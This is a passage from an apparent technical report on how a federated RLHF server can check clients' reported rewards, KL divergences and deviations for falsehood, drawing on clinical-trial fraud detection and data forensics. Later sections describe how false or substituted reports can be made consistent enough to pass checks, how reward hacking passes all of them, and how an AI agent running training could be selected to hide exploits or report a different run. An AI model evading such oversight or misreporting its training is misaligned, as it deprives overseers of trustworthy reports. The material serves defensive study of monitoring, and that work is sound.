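Even a perfectly measured number can look false if the server assumes the wrong order of averaging. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 1 nat. The mean per response is 3 nats. If the client averages over all 1,100 tokens, the server can multiply by the mean length of 550 and recover 3. If the client averages within each response first, the same multiplication gives about 14. Asking for the total per response is safer.

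The client may also send the wrong divergence. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs one KL divergence from the reference policy and another between consecutive policies. With σ = 1, a reward gain of 1 needs at least 0.5 nats from the reference policy, so a client that instead sends the 0.01 nats between its last two policies will appear to be lying. Swift, another training library, logs the divergence only when β is not zero. If a client's reporting script records the missing value as zero, any real gain will look impossible.

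Reported rewards can also be ambiguous. Earlier trusted runs had a proxy gain of 2.0 ± 0.3 at 16 nats. With a β of 0.05, a client with a gain of 2.0 has a penalised gain of 1.2, and it falls outside the band if it reports the penalised figure. In the square-root check, the same mistake makes the client look safer than it is. Rescaling the rewards has a larger effect, because the required divergence grows with the square of the gain. Swift, for example, applies the user's reward weights before it logs the overall mean. If a weight doubles the scores while the server keeps the old σ, a gain of 1.5 becomes 3 and the required divergence rises from 1.1 to 4.5 nats.

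The two mean rewards also have to come from the same prompts. Otherwise, a client that has done no training but whose new prompts happen to score 0.5 higher will report a reward gain of 0.5 at zero KL divergence.

A refreshed reference policy is harder to correct for. Some training runs periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which resets the divergence to zero. Suppose rewards are normal with σ = 1 and a client trains in three phases, each of which raises the mean reward by 1 and moves the policy 0.5 nats from that phase's reference policy. The client then reports a total gain of 3 and a divergence of 0.5 nats from the latest reference policy. Adding up the phases gives 1.5 nats, which still seems too small for that gain. If each phase shifts the policy in the same direction, the divergence from the original reference policy is 4.5 nats, exactly what the gain requires.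 The server can't calculate this from the three separate values, so the client has to keep the original reference policy and measure against it.

### A tolerance for the reward–KL check

Once the conventions match, sampling error remains. Let G be the reported gain. The report falls short of the required divergence by

shortfall = G²/(2σ²) − KL.

A positive shortfall is an apparent violation. To find its standard error, multiply the standard error of each measured number by how fast the shortfall changes with it, then add the squares:

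SE(shortfall)² ≈ SE(KL)² + (G/σ²)² SE(G)² + (G²/σ³)² SE(σ)².

At G = 3 and σ = 1, for example, an error of 0.1 in the gain changes the shortfall by 0.3 nats. The formula assumes the errors are independent. In practice, a sample with unusually high rewards will often have unusually high log-ratios too, because training made high-reward responses more probable. Those errors partly cancel, so the formula usually allows the client a slightly larger discrepancy than it should.

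A reasonable rule is to flag a report when the shortfall exceeds three standard errors. A client exactly on the bound would exceed that threshold by chance about once in 740 reports, and most real clients are well inside the bound.

For example, two clients might both report a reward gain of 3.0, with normally distributed rewards and an estimated σ of 1. Client C reports a KL divergence of 4.0 nats, measured on 64 prompts with one response per prompt from each policy. Client D reports 2.0 nats, measured on 320 prompts with eight responses per prompt from each policy. Because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, we conservatively count each group of eight as one response.

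| | Client C | Client D |
|---|---|---|
| Required KL (nats) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reported KL (nats) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Shortfall (nats) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Contribution of error in KL | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Contribution of error in gain | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Contribution of error in σ | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Standard error of shortfall | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| Shortfall in standard errors | 0.5 | 5.7 |

Client C's result no longer counts as a violation, since an honest client could easily miss by half a standard error. σ contributes the most to the standard error, and the server could reduce that contribution by asking for more responses from the reference policy.

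If client D's responses average 200 tokens, a mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token adds only 0.16 nats to the measured divergence. Its report still violates the check, with a shortfall of 5.3 standard errors. With responses of 2,000 tokens, the same mismatch would add 1.6 nats. The shortfall would drop to 0.9 nats, or about two standard errors, and the server would no longer flag the report. Even with the shorter responses, the server should rule out a refreshed reference policy as the cause before accusing the client.

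Zhang gets a better standard error than the formula's by resampling whole prompts at random and measuring how much the recalculated result varies, which accounts for the resemblance between responses. Averaging over training steps helps less than it seems to, because successive steps are correlated. In one of Zhang's set-ups, the correlation between the measured mismatch at one step and the next was 0.68 to 0.99. If the correlation fades geometrically, 100 steps at 0.68 carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The divergence from the reference policy probably behaves similarly, since it also changes gradually.

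### The minimum report

To apply this test, the server needs at least the following from each client, shown here with client D's values.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers | A fingerprint computed from the weights of the policy, and another for the reference policy |
| Sample counts | 320 prompts, eight responses from each policy, mean length 200 tokens |
| Reward | Raw means of 3.4 and 0.4 on the same prompts, before any penalty or rescaling |
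| KL divergence | 2.0 nats per response, plain estimator, both probabilities from the training program |
| Standard errors | 0.08 for the gain, 0.11 for the divergence and 0.04 for σ, calculated across prompts |

The fingerprints change whenever the weights do, so they reveal when the reference policy has been refreshed or when a report mixes numbers from two versions of the model. The client needs to send sample counts as well as standard errors, because it could widen its tolerance by overstating the standard errors. With 320 independent responses and a divergence of 2 nats, the standard error should be near 0.11, and a client that reports 1.0 should have to explain why.

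## How can a server compare many clients without flagging the merely unusual?

A server that receives the same few metrics from hundreds of clients can use those reports to learn what a normal one looks like, without any trusted runs of its own. It can then look for clients that don't fit the pattern. But honest clients have different data, so some of them won't fit either.

### Measuring distance on several numbers at once

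Reward gain and KL divergence usually rise together, because clients that train for longer move further from the reference policy and gain more. The server should therefore judge the two numbers jointly. A standard tool for this is the Mahalanobis distance, which Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, recommend for finding unusual hospitals in medical trials. Its square is

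D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the client's list of numbers, m is the average list over all clients, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how they vary together. With two numbers, let z₁ and z₂ be the client's distances from the averages in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation. The formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

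Suppose the clients' gains average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, their divergences average 16 nats with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation is 0.9. Client E reports a gain of 2.4 and a divergence of 11 nats. Each number is an ordinary one standard deviation from its average, but the gain is high and the divergence is low, so D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. If the numbers are normally distributed, only about one honest client in 22,000 would be that far out. Client F, with the same gain at 21 nats, has a D² of 1.05, and more than half of honest clients are further out than that. Client E would still pass the square-root check, since 11 nats allows a gain of up to 4.7 when σ is 1.

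The server can also fit a line through all the reports and check the residuals, the differences between the reported gains and the line. Here the line predicts a gain of 1.64 at 11 nats, and honest clients scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.17, so client E's reported gain is 4.4 standard deviations above the line. Residuals are often more practical than D² because the server can replace the line with a curve in √KL or account for the number of training steps.

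Loss can be a third number if all clients compute it the same way. But if loss equals β times the KL estimate, it adds no information, and S has no inverse. If rounding makes the relation slightly inexact, S has an inverse, but tiny rounding errors produce very large distances. The server should test such identities separately and leave one of the linked numbers out of the joint distance.

This comparison needs a fair number of clients, because an outlier shifts the average and inflates the covariance it is measured against. With n clients, D² cannot exceed (n − 1)²/n, which is 3.2 for five clients. D² can reach 20 only with at least 22 clients. Leaving the suspected client's report out of the fit removes this limit, but in a five-client system the server would have to estimate two averages, two variances and a correlation from four reports.

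### How much honest clients differ

Honest clients can differ a great deal. In the five-client Fed-GRPO experiment, which split problems among clients by difficulty, reward deviations differed by up to a factor of four within a round. Guo and colleagues also found that the gaps between mean rewards persisted throughout training. Over the twelve rounds, the deviations rose for some clients and fell for others as they mastered their own problems. A server that excluded the client with the lowest mean reward would probably have removed the hardest problems from training.

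Mixed-effects models, which clinical-trial monitors use for the same reason, treat part of the difference between clients as normal. In the simplest version, the residual of client k in round t is

residual = u_k + e_kt,

where u_k is a lasting difference between this client and the average, and e_kt is noise that changes from round to round. Suppose u_k has a standard deviation of 0.4 across clients and the noise has one of 0.1. A client whose gain is 0.8 above the fitted curve would be eight standard deviations out if the server considered only the noise. Once the model includes lasting differences, the client is 1.9 standard deviations out, which is not remarkable.

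The same allowance also hides dishonest clients, because one that adds 0.4 to every report now looks like an honest client with slightly easier prompts. The server could reduce the allowance by adjusting for the reference policy's score on each client's prompts, but in Fed-GRPO the client would have to report that score too.

### Changes from round to round

Lasting differences between clients matter less if the server compares each client with its own past reports. The server should still compare the changes across clients, because all clients start the round from the same global model. If a good update raises most clients' mean rewards by 0.05, a client that reports the same mean reward as last round has gained 0.05 less than most.

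*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* applies this idea to reported losses, using

relative change = |loss now − loss before| / (loss before).

It flags large changes, and also very small ones while the loss is still high, since a client whose loss never moves may not be training at all. In a test with five clients, one of them dishonest, the final accuracy on handwritten digits was 0.84, against 0.41 without the defence. This result is hard to interpret because plain averaging ignores reported losses, so a false loss alone could not have caused the drop to 0.41, and because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The formula also works poorly for GRPO, where a loss that moves from 0.00002 to 0.00003 has risen by 50% without any meaningful change. The server should instead measure each change in loss as a number of standard errors.

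Reported values that vary too little can be just as suspicious. Take a Fed-GRPO client that generates 2,560 responses per round, about half of which pass. If it draws its prompts at random, chance alone gives its pass rate a standard deviation of at least √(0.25/2,560), or about 0.01. Suppose its reported pass rates over twelve rounds scatter around a smooth trend by only 0.002. An honest client would produce a series this smooth less than once in 100,000 times. A client that invents its numbers can easily produce one unless it adds realistic noise.

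Most detectors that compare rounds use model updates rather than reported numbers, so their results apply here only by analogy. *FLDetector* (2022) predicts each client's update from its history and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also forecasts the next update, so it has little history to use when a client is new. It keeps a fixed number of clients per round, so it can discard honest ones even when nobody is attacking.

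Some designs combine both kinds of comparison to reduce false alarms. *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, by Han, Wu and colleagues, uses a sudden change in one client's model only to trigger a second test. That test compares all the clients and removes any whose distance from the previous global model is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average. With the threshold at three standard deviations, it would wrongly remove about one honest client in 740 if the distances were normally distributed. But with ten clients or fewer it could never remove a client, because no value in a group that small can be more than three standard deviations above the group's average.

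*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) sorts updates into two clusters and treats the more uniform one as suspect, because attackers with a common goal tend to send similar updates. This always produces a suspect cluster, even if every client is honest, so the method also compares each client with its own past. In the paper's description, the server removes an update only if both tests flag it, but in the pseudocode it removes any client flagged by either test. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, the first rule removes 0.25% of honest clients and the second removes 9.75%.

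Histories are also short when clients take part only occasionally. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) calculates how this limits detection. If each client has a 20% chance of joining each round, 63% of clients will have reported fewer than five times after 20 rounds. The server needs 32 reports from a client to have an 80% chance of detecting a constant bias half as large as the noise, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Collecting that many takes about 160 rounds at this rate of participation, while Fed-GRPO's main experiment lasted twelve rounds.

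### What clinical trials have found

Medical trials have faced a similar problem for decades. Dozens of hospitals send data to a coordinating centre, which cannot watch them collect it, and their patients differ for legitimate reasons. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-documented test of statistical monitoring, a reanalysis of a stroke-prevention trial from 1989 to 1995 in which one of 60 centres had committed fraud. That centre had enrolled 438 of the 7,040 patients, and blood tests later showed that its patients had not taken the trial drugs as prescribed. The analysts did not know which centre it was or what it had done.

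Their software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre, comparing its data with those of all the others, and combined the results into one score, the negative base-10 logarithm of an overall p-value. Five centres scored above 1.3, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

| Centre | Patients | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Honest, with older and sicker patients |
| B | 438 | 4.14 | The known fraud |
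| C | 15 | 1.55 | Unusual vital signs and laboratory results |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | Unusual disability scores and drug use |
| E | 143 | 1.46 | More existing illness, many dropouts |

The fraudulent centre ranked second, behind an honest one. The last three flags may be due to chance, because testing 60 centres at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms. If the software had required a p-value below 0.05/60 to allow for this, it would have flagged only A and B, and the scores still could not have shown which of them was fraudulent.

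The reasons behind the scores were more informative. Centre A's patients were unusual in a way that made medical sense. At centre B, blood pressure, pulse and many laboratory results varied too little, both between patients and from one visit to the next, and the centre had reported no minor side effects. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, planted invented patients in real trial data. Their programs found some of them through the same lack of variation, because their values were too close to the average on every measurement at once. The programs missed others, partly because some centres had too few invented patients to stand out.

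The server can copy this check by looking for a D² that is too small, but with only two numbers it needs many rounds, because about 5% of honest clients have a D² below 0.1 in any one round. Even over many rounds, a client whose data really is average may stay below 0.1.

De Viron and colleagues also repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database. The fraudulent centre first crossed the threshold in May 1991, when 25% of its data were in, 13 months before the trial's own team began a detailed statistical assessment of it. This estimate is optimistic because the analysis used cleaned data from a trial already known to contain fraud. Several of the researchers work for CluePoints, the company that sells the software.

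A server in federated RLHF would have much less data than trial monitors do. Monitors see each patient's records, so they can notice that one patient's blood pressure barely changes between visits. The trial's investigators could also test stored blood samples, which settled the matter when comparing centres could not. A Fed-GRPO server receives only one mean and one standard deviation per round for 2,560 rewards, so a client could fake twelve rounds of reports by inventing 24 numbers. If clients reported how many prompts had zero passes, one pass and so on up to eight, the server would get nine numbers per round without the clients revealing any text.

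### Errors that comparison misses

Comparing clients with one another works only if most of them are right. Suppose honest residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4 and one client in a thousand adds 1.0 to its reward gain. That client is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If 30% of clients do the same, they raise the average by 0.3 and the standard deviation to 0.61, so each is only 1.15 standard deviations above the average. Using medians instead of averages helps, but medians also fail once the majority is wrong.

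Han and colleagues assume that at least half of the clients are honest. In practice, the share of bad clients or data that a method can handle can be lower than half. De Viron and colleagues warn that their method may miss problems affecting more than 20% of the data. *FLDetector* was designed for large numbers of malicious clients because earlier defences could withstand only a few in practice.

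Many clients can make the same error without colluding. If 70% of them install a version of TRL that computes "reward_std" over the full batch instead of within each prompt, the other 30% will look abnormal, even though they may be the only ones reporting the metric the server requested.

Slow drift is difficult for a different reason, which is that honest clients drift too. Suppose a client exaggerates its gain by 0.02 in the first round, 0.04 in the second, and so on, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. No single step stands out, but if the server knows the client's usual level, it can add up the deviations over twelve rounds. The total is 1.56, or 4.5 times its standard error, which makes the drift obvious. However, if honest clients' trends also differ by about 0.02 per round, their totals have a standard deviation of about 1.6, and the dishonest client's total no longer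 stands out.

Behfar and Mortier found slow drift the hardest attack to detect in their simulations. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a malicious case higher than a benign one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On slow drift, the AUC was about 0.3 to 0.45, so the detector tended to score attacks as less suspicious than normal behaviour. Their own method compares several models trained on different random groups of clients, instead of using client histories. It did much better on backdoor attacks, which train a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. The AUC for these was about 0.75 to 0.9 when each client was available 20% of the time. The clients in these tests trained on a small set of invented prompts, so real differences between clients could make detection harder.

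### What to do with a flag

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few clients are dishonest. If 10 of 1,000 clients are dishonest, a test that detects 80% of dishonest clients and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will flag 8 dishonest clients and about 50 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

The table shows how this changes with the assumptions. The last row uses the same test with a stricter threshold, assuming normally distributed scores.

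| Dishonest clients | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 1% | 46% | 0.5% | 4.6 | 5 | 48% |

Nobody knows which of the first three rows applies to federated RLHF. De Viron and colleagues note that the true rate of fraud is largely unknown even in clinical trials, though in their experience sloppiness and misunderstanding are much more common than fraud.

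If the server acts on any single flag, repeating the test every round makes it act against more honest clients. Over twelve rounds with independent errors, 46% of honest clients would be flagged at least once. Requiring a second, independent test to flag the same client would leave 6.4 correct flags and 2.5 false ones in the original example. But the second test's errors must have different causes. If unusual prompts caused the first flag and also affect the second test, a second flag adds little evidence.

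A flag should therefore start an inquiry rather than exclude the client. The server can first check the client's software version and definitions, then ask what is different about its prompts. Centre A had a good answer, and so would the Fed-GRPO client with the hardest problems. If the answer doesn't explain the flag, the server can audit randomly chosen parts of the client's run.

While it investigates a flagged client, the server can stop using the doubtful number without discarding the client's work. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* lowers flagged clients' weights for a few rounds. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a three-round penalty, this would leave about one honest client in seven under penalty at any time. In Fed-GRPO, a gentler option is to replace the flagged client's reported deviation with the median of the others'. In the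 earlier example of a client that doubled its deviation, this would return its weight from 33% to 20%. An honest client whose deviation really was that high would lose the same amount of weight until the investigation ended, but its training problems would still be used.

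## Can false numbers be made consistent with one another?

The checks so far catch false numbers that are inconsistent with one another. But false numbers can in principle be as consistent as true ones, and then no test of the numbers alone can distinguish them. How much this matters depends on how consistent false reports are in practice.

### The limit on any test of reported numbers

The argument has three premises:

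1. The server decides whether to flag a client from the reported numbers alone.
2. The server treats identical reports identically, so its rule amounts to a list of reports to flag (or to flag with some fixed probability).
3. False reports follow the same distribution as honest ones, so every possible report is equally common in both groups.

The server therefore flags false reports exactly as often as honest ones. If it flags 5% of honest reports, it also flags 5% of false ones, so a flag does not help tell false reports from honest ones.

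The argument also applies to a client's history, because twelve rounds of numbers can be treated as one long report. History does make consistent false numbers harder to produce, since they must also change from round to round as honest ones do. A more promising approach is for the server to use information beyond the reported numbers, which the argument assumes it doesn't have. In Fed-GRPO, for example, the server also receives each client's model update and could recompute some of the numbers itself.

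Most false reports will match honest ones only roughly. To measure how roughly, take each possible report and find the difference between its probability among false reports and its probability among honest ones. Half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For any test,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

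The left side adds up the differences, false minus honest, over the reports the server flags. It is largest when the server flags exactly the reports that are more common among false reports than among honest ones. Since the differences over all reports sum to zero, the positive ones add up to half the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose the server sorts reports by whether the gain is low, medium or high for the reported divergence. Honest reports split 20%, 60% and 20%, and false ones 10%, 50% and 40%. The total variation distance is half of 10 + 10 + 20, or 20 percentage points. If the server flags every high report, it catches 40% of false reports and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, and no other rule based on these categories can make the difference between those two rates larger than 20 points. If it can wrongly flag only 5% of honest reports, it has to flag a random quarter of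 the high reports, which catches 10% of all false reports.

The same inequality shows what a joint check adds. For two normal distributions with the same spread and means D standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(D/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With several numbers, D is the Mahalanobis distance between the means. In the earlier group of clients, the standard deviation is 0.4 for gains and 5 nats for divergences, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. Suppose a dishonest client adds 0.4 to its gain.

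| What the server examines | What the client changes | Total variation distance | Best detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain only | Gain | 0.38 | 26% |
| Gain and divergence | Gain | 0.75 | 74% |
| Gain and divergence | Gain, and divergence by 5 nats | 0.39 | 27% |

Asking for the divergence nearly triples the detection rate if the client reports it unaltered, but almost all of the benefit disappears if the client changes both numbers together. These figures assume that the server knows the honest distribution exactly, so a real server would do worse.

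### How close people come

People who invent data tend to get each number roughly right but the relations between numbers wrong. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of forensic methods in psychology, found only one study that had used this tendency to detect fabrication. The study had researchers invent results for the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of printed words and slow down when a word names a different colour. Correlations in the invented data sets were far more variable than those in genuine ones.

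*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes a study in which 28 psychology researchers each made up averages and standard deviations for 25 imaginary participants under two conditions. They received €100 each, and the three whose data were hardest to detect could win another €100. Hartgerink compared their data with 21 genuine data sets from a large replication project, using the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each of four correlations separated false data from genuine data. The AUC was 0.82 and 0.83 for the correlations between averages and standard deviations within a condition. It was 0.71 for the averages across conditions and 0.55, close to guessing, for the standard deviations across conditions.

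These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the genuine data sets also supplied the standard for a normal correlation. Other signs worked better. The standard deviations alone separated the genuine data sets from the invented ones perfectly. Only 3 of the 28 invented Stroop effects were within the range of the genuine ones, and most were too large. However, a conventional significance threshold on the standard deviations would have flagged every genuine data set too, so a server using this test would have to compare each report with known honest reports instead of a textbook distribution.

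Hartgerink's other experiment is closer to the situation of a dishonest client, who only has to invent summary numbers. Thirty-nine researchers made up summary results for four studies of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Detection was harder here. The best test of the standard deviations had an AUC of 0.83, but Hartgerink chose it after the planned version had done little better than chance. With a strict threshold, it flagged 9 of the 39 invented sets and none of the 36 genuine ones. Tests of effect sizes had AUCs of about 0.74. Their AUC was about 0.60 for the 11 participants who said they had used random number generators and 0.80 for the others, although the groups were small and self-selected.

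Arithmetic checks have worked less well on published fraud. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers. The GRIM test, which looks for impossible averages, did not separate the two groups. In the retracted papers 98.0% of averages passed, compared with 98.5% in the others. The retracted papers also had a lower rate of misreported p-values, with errors in 5.9% of tests compared with 9.3% in the others. This is plausibly because analysing invented raw data with ordinary software produces arithmetically correct summaries.

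Effect sizes again did better, with a median of 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the comparison papers. A test of each retracted paper against its own comparison papers flagged 19 of 36. But all of these frauds had already been discovered, some because the results looked too good, so frauds with modest effects would be less likely to appear in the sample. Crone also had to estimate many group sizes, which makes the GRIM result less certain.

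The server is therefore more likely to catch false reports by looking for exaggerated results than by looking for arithmetic errors. A client that wants more weight has a motive to overstate its results, just as a researcher who wants a publication does, and a large overstatement would fall outside the band from trusted runs.

### How close software comes

Clients in distributed RLHF run software, so people who type in false numbers by hand may be the wrong comparison. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, tested fabrication by computer, using measurements from 100 real tumours. Each sample had copy-number values, which show gains and losses of DNA, for 17,156 genes. They generated fake samples in three ways: random values within each gene's observed range, values resampled from the real data gene by gene, and values predicted by an imputation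 program, which fills in missing data.

On a plot that reduced all the genes to two dimensions, the random samples lay far from the real ones, but the resampled and imputed samples lay among the real ones. Checking the correlation between two neighbouring genes would have exposed the resampled data but not the imputed data. That correlation was 1.0 in the real tumours. Resampling destroyed it by drawing each gene's value separately, while imputation almost reproduced it, at 0.97.

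Bradshaw and Payne then trained five standard classifiers on 50 real and 25 fake samples and tested them on another 75. They repeated this 50 times with new fakes. The classifiers used either the measurements or only the frequencies of the first two digits after the decimal point. The table gives the range of average accuracy. Labeling every sample real would give 67% accuracy.

| Fake data | Accuracy from measurements | Accuracy from digit frequencies |
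|---|---|---|
| Random | 72–98% | 97–100% |
| Resampled | 58–74% | 85–99% |
| Imputed | 66–100% | 96–100% |

Four of the five classifiers identified every imputed sample from the measurements, even though those samples looked real on the plot and kept the correlation between neighbouring genes. So false data can satisfy the obvious relations and still be easy to detect from a pattern nobody thought to check.

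A server can't count on the same success, because these classifiers were trained on labelled fakes made by the same method as the ones in the test. The server also has far fewer numbers, only 24 from a Fed-GRPO client in twelve rounds. The two best classifiers stayed above 95% accuracy on imputed data with as few as 20 measurements, but this might depend on a quirk of the imputation program.

Invented data often lack the correlations found in real data, but more recent software can preserve them. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes an AI-generated clinical trial in which patients' eye tests before and after surgery were uncorrelated, which helped expose the data as fake. By contrast, *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?*, a study of artificial patients for legitimate research, found a correlation of −0.70 between two symptom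 scores in the artificial patients, compared with −0.73 in the real ones.

### False numbers, numbers from another run, and reward hacking

A report can also mislead if its numbers are true but come from a run other than the one the server asked for. The client might have trained on easy public questions instead of its private prompts, or its reporting script might have read last month's log by mistake. These numbers are consistent with one another because a real run produced them, so the client needs no skill at fabrication. If the substituted run is typical of honest runs, the total variation distance is zero.

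The client can also run exactly the training that the server required and report it truthfully, while the policy learns to exploit its reward. The client then accurately reports the rise in reward and the KL divergence it measured, even though the responses got worse.

| Check | False numbers | True numbers from another run | True numbers from the required run, with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
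| Arithmetic relations | Fail if the client changes one number and not the others tied to it | Pass | Pass |
| Reward–KL bound | Fail if the claimed gain is too large for the claimed divergence | Pass if the server's σ also fits the other run | Pass if σ allows for rare, very high rewards |
| Proxy band from trusted runs | Fail if the claimed gain is outside the band | Pass if the settings and prompts were similar | Pass if the exploit pays about as well as ordinary training |
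| Comparison with other clients and past reports | Fail if the numbers are unusual or too regular | Pass unless the numbers jump when the client switches runs | Pass if the exploit develops gradually or other clients learn it too |

The reward-hacking run passes every correctly specified consistency check because nothing in its report is false. If it fails the reward–KL bound, the server's assumed σ is wrong, as with the reward model that gave a nonsense string a score of 100,000. The two empirical comparisons may usefully flag a hacking run as unusual, but they can't show that its report is false. They also miss hacking that looks like ordinary progress, as the rising proxy scores did in the overoptimization experiments.

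Averages can hide the problem further. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained small language models and had two commercial chatbots judge how helpful their responses were. Abahana counted a case of reward hacking whenever the proxy reward for a prompt rose between two checkpoints and the main judge's rating fell. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking but the averages did not. With PPO and no KL penalty, 37 of 256 comparisons counted as reward hacking.

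That count is weaker evidence than it appears. The proxy reward and the judge's rating both moved in 120 of the 256 comparisons. If they had moved independently, about 34 would have met the definition by chance, so most of the 37 could be noise in the ratings. The study shows why a server that receives only a mean reward can't tell whether a few prompts got much worse, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

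The two kinds of misleading report also need different remedies. To rule out false or substituted numbers, the server needs evidence of which run produced them. In a case of reward hacking, that evidence would only confirm that the numbers were true, so the server needs a measure of quality that the client's training did not optimise.

### When passing the checks becomes a goal

A server usually estimates a check's detection rate from errors made by people who weren't trying to pass the check. The rate can fall once data are selected to pass. Crone and Green warn that a fabricator could run the published tests on invented data and revise the data until they passed. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, found that a customised chatbot could produce medical data that passed forensic analysis. According to Scimex's *Fake medical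 datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, the unrefined data sets had 103 signs of fakery in total, while four of the refined ones appeared completely authentic.

Selection can have this effect even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 training set-ups, 100 of which lead to reward hacking. An empirical check flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Of the 875 that pass, only 20 (2.3%) lead to reward hacking, so the check has worked well. The developer then keeps the ten set-ups with the highest reported reward. If hacking raises the proxy reward more than real improvement does, most of the ten could come from those 20.

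The developer now bases the next 1,000 set-ups on the winners. The new set-ups will tend to share whatever kept the winners from being caught, such as an exploit that raises the reward gradually. The check may then catch far fewer than 80% of the hacking runs, even though neither the check nor the developer's honesty has changed.

An AI agent that runs the training could face the same pressure. If its developers reward it when the server accepts its reports, they reinforce whatever led to acceptance. That could be careful training and accurate records, but it could also be choosing settings in which reward hacking barely affects the reported numbers, or reporting a different run. The reward is the same in each case, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer honest reporting. In terms of the limiting argument, this selection moves the distribution of misleading reports toward that of honest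 ones and reduces the total variation distance that any check depends on.

KL divergence is a weak safeguard against this. Gao and colleagues point out that extremely small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks a medical assistant about a particular drug, and the assistant goes from recommending it 1% of the time to 99%. The KL divergence on those prompts is at least 4.5 nats, but that adds only 0.0045 nats to the average over all prompts, far too little to notice in a reported KL of 2 nats with a standard error of 0.11. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean reward can change by at most 0.001.

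Limiting divergence might even favour such changes. Under a strict KL limit, an optimiser does best by gaining the most reward per nat, and exploiting a flaw in the reward model may gain more per nat than real improvement does. A server that treated low divergence as a sign of safety would then select for narrow exploits.

Keeping the checks secret would make it harder to select false numbers that pass them, but researchers disagree about whether secrecy is wise. Bradshaw and Payne published their code as a proof of concept and wrote that they would not have released an easy-to-use tool. Hartgerink argued that secrecy would help fraudsters, because fewer people could investigate a suspicion. In distributed RLHF, the server has to publish its definitions of the statistics, because honest clients would otherwise fail checks by computing the wrong ones. It could still withhold its thresholds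 and the prompts on which it measures quality.

### Why the checks are still worth running

The limiting argument applies to reports that match honest ones. Many bad reports won't, because they contain careless errors that nobody designed to look consistent. Crone and Green recount how investigators compared the mean and standard deviation that a food laboratory had reported for the number of carrots eaten by children aged three to five. Together, the two numbers suggested that some children had eaten at least 46 carrots. A client that confuses per-token with per-response divergence, or reads the wrong column of a log, can produce an equally absurd combination.

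Adding a number to the report also can't reduce the total variation distance, because the server can ignore it. It may increase the distance a lot, as the divergence did when the client changed only its gain. The server should still set one false-alarm rate for all its checks together, or each new check will flag more honest clients.

Even when a client knows every relation, the checks limit how much it can claim. For example, a Fed-GRPO client might have a mean reward of 0.90 and share the weight equally with four others, all five with deviations of 0.20. Doubling its reported deviation would raise its weight from 20% to 33%, but the arithmetic limit at that mean is 0.283, which keeps the weight to 26% unless the client also changes its mean. A false deviation within the limit may go unnoticed, but it gains the client less than half as much weight as doubling would.

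A failed check also gives the server a reason to ask for the underlying records, which are harder to invent than a summary. *Can I trust this paper?* describes an editor who requested the raw data behind 41 papers whose results looked too good. The authors withdrew 21 immediately, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. The editor had picked these papers because they looked suspicious, and authors can have innocent reasons for withholding data, but the request still settled far more than another statistical test on the published numbers could have.

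## What evidence ties the reported numbers to the training run?

A server that has a client's weights or responses can compute some of the reported numbers itself instead of judging whether they look plausible together. How many it can compute depends on what the client sends.

### Recomputing from weights

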